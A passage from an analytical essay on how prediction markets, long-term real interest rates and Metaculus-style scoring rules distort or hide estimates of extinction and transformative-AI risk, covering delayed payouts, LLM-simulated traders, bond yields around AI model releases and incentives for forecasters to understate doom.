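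If Dan could count on 3.25% interest for all ten years and put it into more of the same contracts, he would buy YES below about 0.9 cents and NO whenever YES cost more than about 8 cents. The range in which he wouldn't trade is much narrower than the original 0.7 to 33 cents, but a price of 8 cents is still eight times too high for a 1% event.

If Dan would otherwise buy shares returning 10% a year, the same interest would leave a range of about 0.5 to 47 cents. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because NO on a 1% event is much safer than shares as long as the exchange survives, but many prediction-market traders like risk and may well compare contracts with shares. Antweiler proposed that the exchange invest traders' money in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. This would compensate people like Dan better than a flat rate, although someone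 would have to bear the loss if the portfolio fell.

Prices on the two exchanges suggest that interest helps. Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts stay closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, which paid no interest for most of the period their data cover. But the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. Gebele and Matthes warn that paying interest on only some contracts, as Polymarket does, could backfire. A trader who holds both YES and NO on an eligible contract earns 4% with little risk, and may demand a better return on contracts that pay no interest. They do not yet see clear signs of this.

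An exchange can also return part of the money early. Suppose traders can bet on whether a disaster will first happen before 2040, in the 2040s, or in neither period. Someone who buys NO on both periods will collect at least one dollar, because the disaster can't first happen in both. The exchange can therefore pay out a dollar immediately and leave the trader with a YES contract on "neither". Polymarket does something similar in some markets with several outcomes, and Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts there trade closer to a dollar. In this example, the discount would fall by about half. An exchange can't return money early in this way on a stand-alone question about whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050.

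### Simulated traders

Long-dated contracts that have paid interest for their whole life are only beginning to resolve, so Maresca simulated a market. In each session, ten traders run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 had $10,000 each and instructions to maximize their final wealth. The true probability of the event was 5% or 95%. The traders didn't know it, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made at that probability. After ten rounds of trading, they put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one.

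In some sessions the contract paid out after four days, when the other assets earned almost nothing. In others it paid out after two years, when the safe asset earned 8% and the risky one 20% on average. Maresca ran both versions with and without interest on the contracts, for 100 sessions each.

| Result at the end of trading | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
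|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 percentage points, while the extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted six. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. Interest had a far larger effect on participation, which rose from 17% to 62% of traders' wealth. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the effect of delay on prices, and that interest helps mainly by bringing traders back. In the example with 100 evenly spread traders, participation also collapsed but the price did not change.

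The small price effect is less certain than it looks. The 0.72 points measure the size of errors in either direction, so they do not show that contracts on unlikely events cost 0.72 cents too much. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer instead of the last trade, the increase was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. The 83% is a ratio of two small, imprecise numbers, so the true share could be much lower.

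The simulated traders may also have paid too little attention to what they could earn elsewhere. Without interest on contracts, a trader who put the event at 5% would have to buy NO for less than 88 cents to beat the safe 8%. But the average error was only 2.8 points, so NO must usually have cost more than 90 cents. The traders who held it seem to have given up safe interest for a smaller expected gain. If real people were more careful, they would hold less NO, and the price could be further off.

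Maresca expects language models to be at least as rational as human traders, which would make the small effect more convincing, but the arithmetic here suggests they are not. The experiment also left out cautious traders, who had rarely bought contracts in trial runs. It covered only one contract over two years, on an event with a 5% or 95% probability, so applying its result to a 1% event over ten years is guesswork.

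### Delay when the event is extinction

Unlike the winners discussed so far, people who bet YES on human extinction could never collect. If there were no delay before NO paid out, people with idle savings would therefore buy NO until the YES price was close to zero.

Traders won't pay a high price for NO if they must wait ten years and earn no interest. NO is worth at most 68 cents to them, even if they ignore every outcome in which they die, so they buy it only when YES costs more than 32 cents. They won't buy YES for profit either, because its payoff would be worthless. The price could therefore stay anywhere between zero and 32 cents for years, whether people put the risk of extinction at 0.01% or 30%.

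One effect pushes the price down and the other pushes it up. Together they leave a range of prices at which nobody has a reason to trade, rather than cancelling out to a price near the average belief.

Clara's broader contract covers a 6% chance of survivable catastrophe and a 4% chance of extinction, so profit-seekers still buy YES if it is cheap enough. If the contract pays in ten years and a dollar keeps its usual value for survivors, people with her beliefs and idle savings buy YES only below about 4 cents, and buy NO only when YES costs more than about 37 cents. The true total risk of 10% is between those prices, so the market price could easily be too low or too high.

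Paying interest would narrow both ranges, but it would make only one of the prices more accurate. If the exchange paid as much interest as traders could earn elsewhere, Clara's contract would trade at 6.25 cents and the extinction contract at almost zero, as they would without a delay. The extinction contract's price would then be a more reliable measure of what traders will pay, but no better a measure of how worried they are.

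### Who still trades at a few cents

If profit-seekers stay out, it is unclear why contracts on distant, unlikely events trade at all. Page and Clemen encountered this puzzle on Intrade. In their model, nobody pays more than 1/b for a contract, so a NO contract should never trade near a dollar long before it pays out, but NO contracts on Intrade did. Prices near 0 and 100 cents also matched the actual frequencies fairly well, although the model predicts the largest errors there.

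Page and Clemen suggest that some of the remaining traders trade for fun and that others want to send the public a message through the price. They find it unsatisfying to explain these traders as unusually patient, because even a patient person could earn interest elsewhere. The good match near 0 and 100 cents is also less reassuring than it seems, because a contract at 1 cent can't be more than one percentage point too high. The error looks small on a chart even if the true chance is one in a million.

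Sending such a message can be cheap. Suppose an activist wants an exchange to show a 5% chance of extinction by the end of 2036, and offers to buy 500 YES contracts at 5 cents each, which ties up $25. To take the offer, someone has to buy 500 NO contracts for $475 and wait ten years. That person ends up with $500 if humanity survives, but could have had $703 by investing at 4% a year. Even someone who is sure there is no danger would therefore end up about $200 worse off by taking the $25 offer.

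The activist might not even need anyone to accept the order. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so an unfilled order can move the displayed price. Kalshi shows the price of the last trade, which can be months old if hardly anyone trades. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* describes a Kalshi contract due in 2030 with at most a few thousand dollars in trades and open orders. Maresca cites research finding that thin markets are easier to manipulate and that the effects can last.

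Traders can try to push the exchange's displayed risk up or down, but pushing it down takes more money. Offering to sell 500 YES contracts at 1 cent means putting up $495 for the matching NO contracts, about twenty times as much as the offer meant to show a high risk requires.

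## What long-term interest rates can reveal

Fear of extinction should affect bond prices, even though nobody sells a bond that pays out on extinction. People who expect to die before they can spend their savings have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which would push interest rates up. Governments borrow for up to 30 years at a time from an enormous number of lenders, so far more money is invested at long-term interest rates than is bet at any prediction market's price.

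The relevant figure is the real interest rate, which leaves out inflation. Investors can read it from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices.

### The interest-rate equation

Suppose a saver thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years. If people survive, a dollar will be worth as much to her then as it is now. She will lend $1 for ten years only if she is promised at least $1.11, because 90% of $1.11 is about $1. That is an interest rate of about 1.05% a year.

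The standard equation, which economists call the Ramsey rule, includes two other reasons why lenders want interest:

real interest rate = impatience + extinction risk + γ × growth

Impatience is how much people discount next year's enjoyment just because it comes later. Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. Growth is how fast people expect their consumption to rise. People who expect to be richer later are more willing to spend now, and γ measures how strong this effect is. If γ is 1, as it is with logarithmic utility, a person who consumes 1% more values an extra dollar about 1% less.

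With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 3%. A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years raises it to about 4.05%. In general, if the chance of extinction over T years is p, the rate rises by −ln(1 − p)/T. The table gives the increase in percentage points a year.

| Chance of extinction | Ten-year rate, risk spread over 10 years | 30-year rate, risk spread over 30 years |
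|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

If most savers believed that doom was nearly certain within ten years and acted on that belief, the effect on long-term interest rates would be obvious. Belief in a 10% risk over 30 years would raise rates by only a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to separate from the effects of the other things that move them.

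### Late AI or mistaken markets

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning to ask whether investors expected advanced AI soon. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%, which looked far too low for a world about to face either extinction or explosive growth. They concluded that either markets are right and such AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

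*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the essay, defines aligned transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as AI that causes human extinction. Interest rates are useful because expecting either outcome should push them up, whereas share prices might rise with growth and fall with the risk of extinction. But a high rate alone would not show which outcome investors expected.

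Most of the paper's new evidence concerns growth. Chow and colleagues compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher rates came before faster growth. These periods overlap heavily, so the data contain fewer independent observations than the number of periods suggests. The researchers therefore also used forecasters' surveys from 89 countries over about 30 years, and changes in growth expectations that followed valuable new patents. Higher expected growth was again linked to higher long-term rates. Earlier studies had often found a weak or negative link, but many used short-term rates or rougher measures of expected inflation. The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, reports the same positive link between countries' growth and their medium-term real rates.

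This is decent support for the growth term in the equation, but it doesn't test the extinction term. For that term, the paper relies on theory and on other people's studies of mortality and saving.

Real rates have risen a good deal since the essay appeared. In the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. The 30-year rate reached 3.02% on 20 August, according to Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026), and was about 2.95% in late September. The ten-year real rate was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

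If the 30-year rate has risen by about 1.4 percentage points since 2022 and fear of extinction caused all of the rise, the equation implies that investors' estimate of the risk of extinction over 30 years rose by about 34 percentage points from near zero. Hardly anyone believes this happened, but an increase that large could go unnoticed because economists regard a rate change of this size as normal.

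Halperin still thinks that investors are not expecting an AI revolution soon, at least "with any strong degree of confidence". How much rates rise depends on that confidence. If everyone were sure that 30% growth was about to begin, rates would have to rise to about 30%. If they gave it a 10% chance and otherwise expected 2% growth, the ten-year rate would rise by slightly less than one percentage point. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be about 14 times richer, so an extra dollar would be worth very little to them. An unlikely boom therefore has almost the same effect on the rate as an equally unlikely extinction.

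Today's rates are strong evidence against the idea that most investors are confident AI will soon transform or end the world, but they do little to rule out that the average investor puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%.

### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to look at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives, rather than at their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If new models made investors expect either doom or rapid growth, the equation predicts that long-term yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) would rise.

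Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The drop often began before the release date, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Many other things moved bond prices in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with random dates from the same calendar years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, random dates produced results as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time with a window of three weeks on either side of the release, and 13% of the time with six weeks. The evidence that bond prices moved unusually around the releases is therefore reasonably good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

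They also divided the releases by how Metaculus forecasts of the arrival of the first general AI changed around each one. The median date moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved closer. The declines therefore coincided with news of faster progress, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts.

### What the falling yields mean

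The 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, interpreted the declines using a simple model in which one typical consumer sets all prices. In that model, a falling yield means investors expect slower growth, think an extreme outcome is less likely, or both. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question "No" and quoted this result.

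The July 2026 version reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, since news about AI moves the prices of government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI companies. It still reports the simple model's figures, but lists several other explanations and says that the data cannot distinguish between them.

The simple model's figures are hard to take literally. They imply that each release reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or a future so rich that money no longer matters) by about 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. But the 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. If the chance of an extreme outcome had accounted for 2.93 points of that rate, impatience and expected growth together would have had to contribute minus 1.3%. The figures could fit only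 if expectations of an extreme outcome kept building up between releases and collapsing around them, which would be odd.

Andrews and Farboodi also test whether a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could by itself explain how bond prices moved around the releases. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that both pay in 2045 would be worthless if everyone were dead by then. A change in the risk of extinction should therefore raise or lower both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ordinary bonds gained value relative to the protected ones, most clearly at maturities of nine years or more, so something else must have changed too, possibly expected inflation.

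The test doesn't rule out a rise in fear of extinction. Suppose a release raises the yearly extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points but also makes bondholders expect 0.1 points less growth in their own consumption. If γ is 2, the real yield changes by 0.05 − 0.2, a fall of 0.15 points, even though fear has risen. A lower yield therefore isn't necessarily a sign of less fear.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) further complicates the original study's result by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nearly all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their makers keep the trained model to themselves. The expanded sample had 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by roughly 0.1 around open ones, so they hardly moved when all the releases were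 combined.

The difference between open and closed releases is weak evidence that investors think open models make catastrophe more likely, as some critics argue they do because nobody can recall them or restore safeguards that users remove. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive shifted in much the same way around both kinds of release, and Björkegren found no meaningful difference according to how capable the model was. The pattern could just as well reflect who will profit from AI, or how much firms will borrow to install it. The rise around open releases was also harder to distinguish from the general trend than the fall around closed ones. Once open releases are included, there is no clear evidence that AI releases as a whole pushed investors' fears in either direction.

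AI releases also do not explain why rates have risen in recent years. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) examined estimates of the real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. These estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in three-day windows around 26 AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the increase, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Most of the release dates come from Andrews and Farboodi's list, so this is a check on their result rather than a separate confirmation.

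In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) blames government debt for the high yields, partly because yields barely changed when AI shares fell sharply in early November 2026. A single week is weak evidence. Fear of AI might account for some of the unexplained rise in yields, but most of that rise came between 2021 and 2023, and few investors were thinking about AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

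### Why fear or growth can lower rates

The equation assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. If people survived, they would benefit from having savings, so anyone who expects a survivable catastrophe has a reason to save more. If government bonds still pay out afterwards, this extra saving pushes interest rates down.

Clara puts the chance of survivable catastrophe at 6% and of extinction at 4%, and the two risks can have offsetting effects on the interest rate she requires. If a dollar keeps its usual value for survivors, these risks add about 0.4 percentage points to her annual ten-year rate. If a dollar is worth twice as much to survivors, they lower the rate by 0.2 points. The effects cancel out when a dollar is worth about 1.7 times its usual value, which is also the value at which her YES contract trades at the true probability. So a bond market full of people like Clara could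 show no sign of a 10% risk of catastrophe.

Faster growth can also lower interest rates, depending on who gains from it. In Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth toward owners of risky assets such as shares. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds gain little and may expect their wages to lose value, so they save more. In the model in Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), optimism about AI first raises the real rate as firms compete for money to invest, but a lasting boom later leaves the economy with a lower rate.

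An earlier model by Maresca, from 2025, produced the opposite result. The share of AI's labour that a household controls depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. Owners of capital accept a lower ordinary return because they also expect a larger share later. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. This can happen without anyone in the model fearing extinction, so a jump in rates could be a sign of competition for wealth.

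The models in which interest rates fall depend on assumptions about income distribution that Scott Sumner doesn't find plausible. He may be right about the size of the effect, but the conclusion that rates must rise also assumes a particular distribution, in which bondholders share in the growth.

The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on what people will be able to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that an extra dollar loses value if growth brings only more of the same goods, because people soon have enough of them, but that it need not if AI brings goods that don't exist yet. Someone who expects a costly treatment in 2040 that adds 30 healthy years to her life has an excellent reason to save for it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an appendix to the latest paper by Chow and colleagues accepts that an increasing variety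 of goods, or consumers who don't look far ahead, can break the link between growth and rates.

Many people who fear AI also expect it to transform the economy if it doesn't kill them. If the prospect of growth pushes long-term interest rates down and the prospect of extinction pushes them up, both beliefs could spread without changing the rate. This could bias estimates of how much people fear extinction, which is a worse problem than noise.

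### Whether frightened people save less

All of this assumes that people who fear extinction change how much they save. The best historical test is the Cold War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), the economist Joel Slemrod compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the world is closer to disaster. Americans saved less when the clock was closer to midnight. Slemrod later compared countries and found that people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely.

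That is what the theory predicts, but the evidence is thin. The *Bulletin* had moved the clock only about a dozen times by 1986, and many other things that affect saving changed over the same decades. Pensions, taxes and the age of the population affect saving too, and they differ between countries. A nuclear war could also destroy people's houses and bank accounts without killing them, which is a separate reason not to save. The studies measure saving, not interest rates. A country where people fear war may save much less without paying much more interest if it can borrow from countries where people are less afraid.

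People who expect a catastrophe have a reason to save less, because saving means giving up things they could enjoy now, such as a holiday this summer, for a retirement they may not live to see. One might object that they will plan as if they expect to survive, since their plans matter only if they do. A losing card player reasons this way when she plays as though the one card that could save her is coming next. But only the final result counts in a card game, whereas people can enjoy the holiday even if the world ends in 2035.

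The objection is stronger for people whose main aim is to influence the future. A donor who wants to reduce the risk of extinction, or a parent thinking about a child's education, may sensibly focus on the scenarios in which their money can still help. People also save out of habit, and few recalculate their pension contributions after reading something alarming about AI.

On the other hand, a risk of extinction should discourage saving more than an ordinary risk of death, because someone who expects to die young may still save for her children. Halperin's explanation of the theory assumes that savers don't want to leave money behind. That is doubtful for ordinary deaths, but it causes almost no error for extinction, which leaves no heirs.

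### Borrowing limits and short sales

Limits on borrowing could keep people's fear of extinction from affecting interest rates, much as limits on short selling keep pessimists' views out of prices in Miller's model. Bryan Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing massively, but that may be partly because banks won't lend them that much.

To see how much this matters, suppose 100 people each earn $100,000 now and will earn the same in ten years. Each also owns a government bond that will pay $20,000 at that point. They have logarithmic utility and no impatience. If nobody fears extinction, the interest rate settles at 1.8% a year. Now let ten of them become afraid:

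| | The ten put the risk at 50% | The ten are certain of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| They can borrow freely | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| They can sell their bonds but not borrow | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| All 100 people share the average belief | 2.4% | 2.9% |

If the ten can borrow freely, the rate rises by more than the average belief would justify, because they try to spend their future wages as well as their savings. If they can't borrow, they can't move the rate any further once they have sold their bonds, so it stays at 2.2% whether they think extinction has a 50% chance or is certain. The rate then understates the average fear, much as in Miller's result.

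But worried people can influence interest rates more than pessimists can influence prices in Miller's market, because most people have some savings and can stop adding to them. A worried 40-year-old who cancels her pension contributions reduces the supply of savings as much as one who borrows an equal sum.

Moderate pessimists would mostly do that rather than borrow, because a loan, like a private bet, would usually cost them more than they could expect to gain from it. If government bonds return 3% above inflation and a bank charges 7%, someone who was content to hold the bonds gains from borrowing only if she puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 33%. A borrowing limit therefore mainly restrains people with extreme views, such as Greg Colbourn, who said that banks would not lend to him.

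Professional investors can easily bet against government bonds, for instance by selling Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver bonds at a later date for a price fixed now. But the bet pays only if other people grow more afraid while there is still time to collect, and even then it doesn't pay much. If everyone came to believe in a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would fall by 10%. By comparison, the rise in the 30-year real rate from 1.6% to about 3% was enough to reduce the price of such a bond by about a third. An investor who is right about the risk could easily lose more from an unrelated move in rates than she would gain from others agreeing with her.

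Some of the largest bondholders have little reason to respond to the risk of extinction. Pension funds and insurers hold long-term bonds to cover payments they have promised to make decades from now. In September 2026 the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of its long-term bonds but did not receive enough offers. Kotok suspects that the owners had matched the bonds to their future obligations and didn't want to sell them. The manager of such a fund has to be able to pay the pensioners if they live, and would face no consequences for holding too many bonds if everyone died.

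Borrowing limits reduce pessimists' influence on interest rates, but they matter less than short-sale constraints do for a private AI company, because savers can act on their fears by saving less, which doesn't require a loan. Even if every saver believed there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2056 and acted on it, the 30-year rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. That rise would be hard to attribute to fear of extinction, since economists still cannot explain most of a one-point rise that has already happened.

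## How platforms score forecasts of extinction

Forecasters on Metaculus risk only their scores. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate those scores, so a forecaster who fears extinction scores better by forecasting zero than by giving the probability she believes.

### Scores that only survivors receive

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. If she could receive a score whatever happened, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying zero. If she receives a score only when humanity survives, she gets 0.01 for saying 10% and 0 for saying zero. In general, a survivor who forecast r gets a score of r², which is lowest at zero however high her real estimate was. The formula is the same, but the rule is no longer proper because forecasts are never scored if extinction happens.

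Metaculus's logarithmic score has the same flaw. According to the site's *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score is 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast, and forecasts must be between 0.1% and 99.9%. The table shows what a forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 10% could earn.

| Forecast of extinction | Points if humanity survives | Points if it does not | Average if both outcomes counted |
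|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 | +53 |
| 1% | +99 | −564 | +32 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 | 0 |

Nobody can deduct points after extinction, so forecasters can raise their scores by understating the risk, and those who are most worried gain the most. Someone who believes the risk is 10% gains 15 points by reporting 0.1% instead. Reporting 0.1% would gain 100 points for someone who believes 50%, and about one point for someone who believes 1%.

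A question that also covers survivable catastrophes gives a less extreme result. Clara believes there is a 6% chance of a survivable catastrophe and a 4% chance of extinction, so her best forecast is 6.25%, which is also her break-even price as a trader. A dollar may be worth more than usual after a disaster, but points are unlikely to be. If there is only a one-in-four chance that Metaculus would still be scoring forecasts after a survivable catastrophe, Clara's best forecast falls to 1.6%.

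### Metaculus's appeal to good faith

Metaculus acknowledged the problem on a question about whether the site would exist in 2030. In a note quoted by a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus told forecasters that predicting 99% would maximize their points whatever the true probability, because "a non-existent Metaculus cannot make you lose points". It then urged them to predict in good faith.

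Many forecasters seem to have given up some points on this question. In November 2024, Metaculus showed a community forecast of 95%, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so roughly half the forecasters had said 95% or less. If the site survives, a forecast of 95% earns about six points fewer than one of 99%. These forecasters may still have given a higher probability than they believed, since nobody knows how many of them privately believed 80%.

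Metaculus' current *FAQ* addresses a closely related problem by requiring every yes-or-no question to have a clear way to resolve as either answer. It tells administrators to annul any question that doesn't, even if the event happens. One example asked whether any prediction market would lose its users at least $1 million. A news report could have established YES, but establishing NO would have taken an absurd amount of research. Shrewd forecasters could therefore have raised their forecasts, knowing that only YES would ever count.

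A question on extinction has the opposite imbalance. If administrators applied the rule strictly, they would annul the question, and nobody would gain from forecasting zero or from forecasting carefully. But in January 2025, Metaculus was still taking forecasts on whether humans would go extinct before 2100.

Metaculus can never score the answers to one of its questions, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), which asks when the last human would die. If humanity survives, the question doesn't apply, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the answers. The 66 people who answered gave a median of 2046. They could not gain points by distorting their answers or by thinking hard about them.

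### Points that arrive in 2100

Forecasters have noticed that giving extinction a low probability helps their scores. One commenter on Metaculus, half joking, recommended giving extinction before 2100 the lowest possible probability. When a reader quoted this advice in the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another replied that it made little sense, because hardly anyone will care about points in 2100. The replies included estimates of a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists then, a 1% chance that a given user is alive, and a 15% chance that such a user still cares, which multiply to a chance of about one in 10,000 that all three are true.

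With odds like that, even a slight preference for honesty is enough to keep a forecast close to the forecaster's belief. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10% and dislikes misstating her belief in proportion to the squared gap between it and her forecast. If she cares equally about her Brier score, which she receives only if humanity survives, her best forecast is 5.3%. If she cares about the score one ten-thousandth as much as she cares about honesty, her best forecast is 9.999%.

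A reward too small to distort a forecast is also too small to improve it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten had given up on Metaculus because points that would arrive in a decade were not worth the effort. Another expected long-term forecasts to be no better than those of a group asked for probabilities without any reward. Medals don't help, because Metaculus assigns each question to a leaderboard that lasts at least as long as the question does, according to its *Medals FAQ*. One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity, opened in January 2019 and should resolve more than 82 years later, in June 2101.

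The scoring rule gives forecasters little reason to try hard on questions about 2100, so their forecasts are close to an opinion poll of people who enjoy forecasting. They may still try hard out of curiosity or pride.

The spread of forecasts puts a rough limit on how much deliberate understatement could matter. By January 2025, 1,285 people had given a median of 1% on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%. The site accepts nothing below 0.1%, so about a quarter of the forecasts were at the minimum. Some of those people surely meant it, and some would have gone lower if they could. But if all of them were gaming the score and their real beliefs were spread like everyone else's, the median belief would be the median of the remaining forecasts, somewhere between 1% and 8%. That could be a large error, though the assumption is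 extreme. This estimate also leaves out anyone who lowered a forecast from, say, 5% to 1%.

### Questions that can end early

For most disasters, a forecaster who correctly says YES gets her score early, while one who correctly says NO has to wait until the deadline. This can push forecasts up. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a severe case on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question actually stayed open.

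Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, and the question closes as NO after a year. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and zero from then on. If the event happens, the question closes immediately, and those two weeks make up her entire score of (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of her score. On average she expects

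0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is 74%, although she believes the probability is 10%. A rule like this would greatly inflate forecasts of a survivable catastrophe. With extinction, the first term disappears because nobody is left to receive that score, so she again scores best by forecasting zero.

The solution is to set each day's weight in advance, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 of the score whatever happens. Metaculus did this when Sempere and Lawsen wrote their paper, and still does. Good Judgment, the company behind the other site, told them it knew about the flaw. It said it had raised the problem during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's own superforecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

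Even if a platform fixes the weights, forecasters can still care more about points they would receive sooner. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading user of another site, CSET-Foretell, on a question about antitrust lawsuits that could resolve YES at any time but NO only years later. He expected a lot of points if it resolved YES early, but wrote that by the time it could resolve NO, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". If someone like him puts a survivable disaster in the next few years at 10%, and cares a tenth as much about points in 2100 as about points now, his best forecast under the Brier score is 53%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because few people would care about points just after a disaster that had killed a tenth of humanity.

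### Easy questions and copied forecasts

Forecasters can also lower their average Brier score by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly, because she would expect to score worse than 0.09 on it. By contrast, a question about extinction is safe for anyone willing to answer zero, because she gets a perfect score if humanity survives and no score if it doesn't. Such questions therefore attract people who will answer zero, which lowers the combined forecast.

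Scores that compare forecasters with one another can have the opposite effect. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Suppose everyone else puts extinction by 2030 at 1%, and a forecaster who is sure humanity will survive says 0.1%. If humanity survives, she gains only 0.9 points. In *New Tournament Scoring*, a post explaining changes at Metaculus, Sylvain treats 20 points a question as the mark of a good forecaster. Metaculus awards Peer Accuracy medals for the best average, so a good forecaster would lower her average, and her chances of a medal, by answering. If confident optimists skip the question for this reason, the forecast will be too high. Tournaments largely avoid the problem because they add up Peer scores and count a skipped question as zero.

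A person who knows nothing about a question can still gain by copying the crowd. Suppose two forecasters have said 10% and 50%, and a third copies their average of 30%:

| | Average Brier score of the first two | Brier score of the copier |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| It does not happen | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Sempere and Lawsen prove that if the other forecasters disagree and the site compares a forecaster with the average of their scores, someone who copies the community forecast will beat that average whether or not the event happens. One of the two, who ranked among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by doing this under the points system the site used in 2021.

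Copied forecasts slow the crowd's response to news because they add weight to older opinions. This keeps the extinction forecast too low when concern about AI is growing and too high when it is fading. Metaculus stopped using points as its main score in late 2023 and now hides the community forecast during the first part of many tournament questions. But once the forecast is visible, copying it still improves a forecaster's score on average, because the crowd scores better than most of its members. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts that people don't renew, by default after 10% of a question's life, which is eight years for a question that runs from 2019 to the end of 2099.

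### Withheld information and prizes

Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. Peer scores on each question sum to zero, so a forecaster who helps others improve lowers her own score. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters had commented on 16% or less of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realizing that keeping quiet was an advantage, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. In a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress, the organizers eventually required each participant to post at least three comments.

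Secrecy lowers an extinction forecast if people are withholding alarming evidence about AI systems, and raises it if they are withholding good reasons for calm. Metaculus now gives medals for useful comments, which partly offsets the incentive to stay silent.

Prizes for the top few places encourage bold guesses, as in the football contest that Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player, facing 30 others, knew the exact odds of every outcome. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported those odds honestly, 16.2% when she distorted one answer in the best way they found, and 17.3% when she distorted two. The gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared once a tournament had about ten questions.

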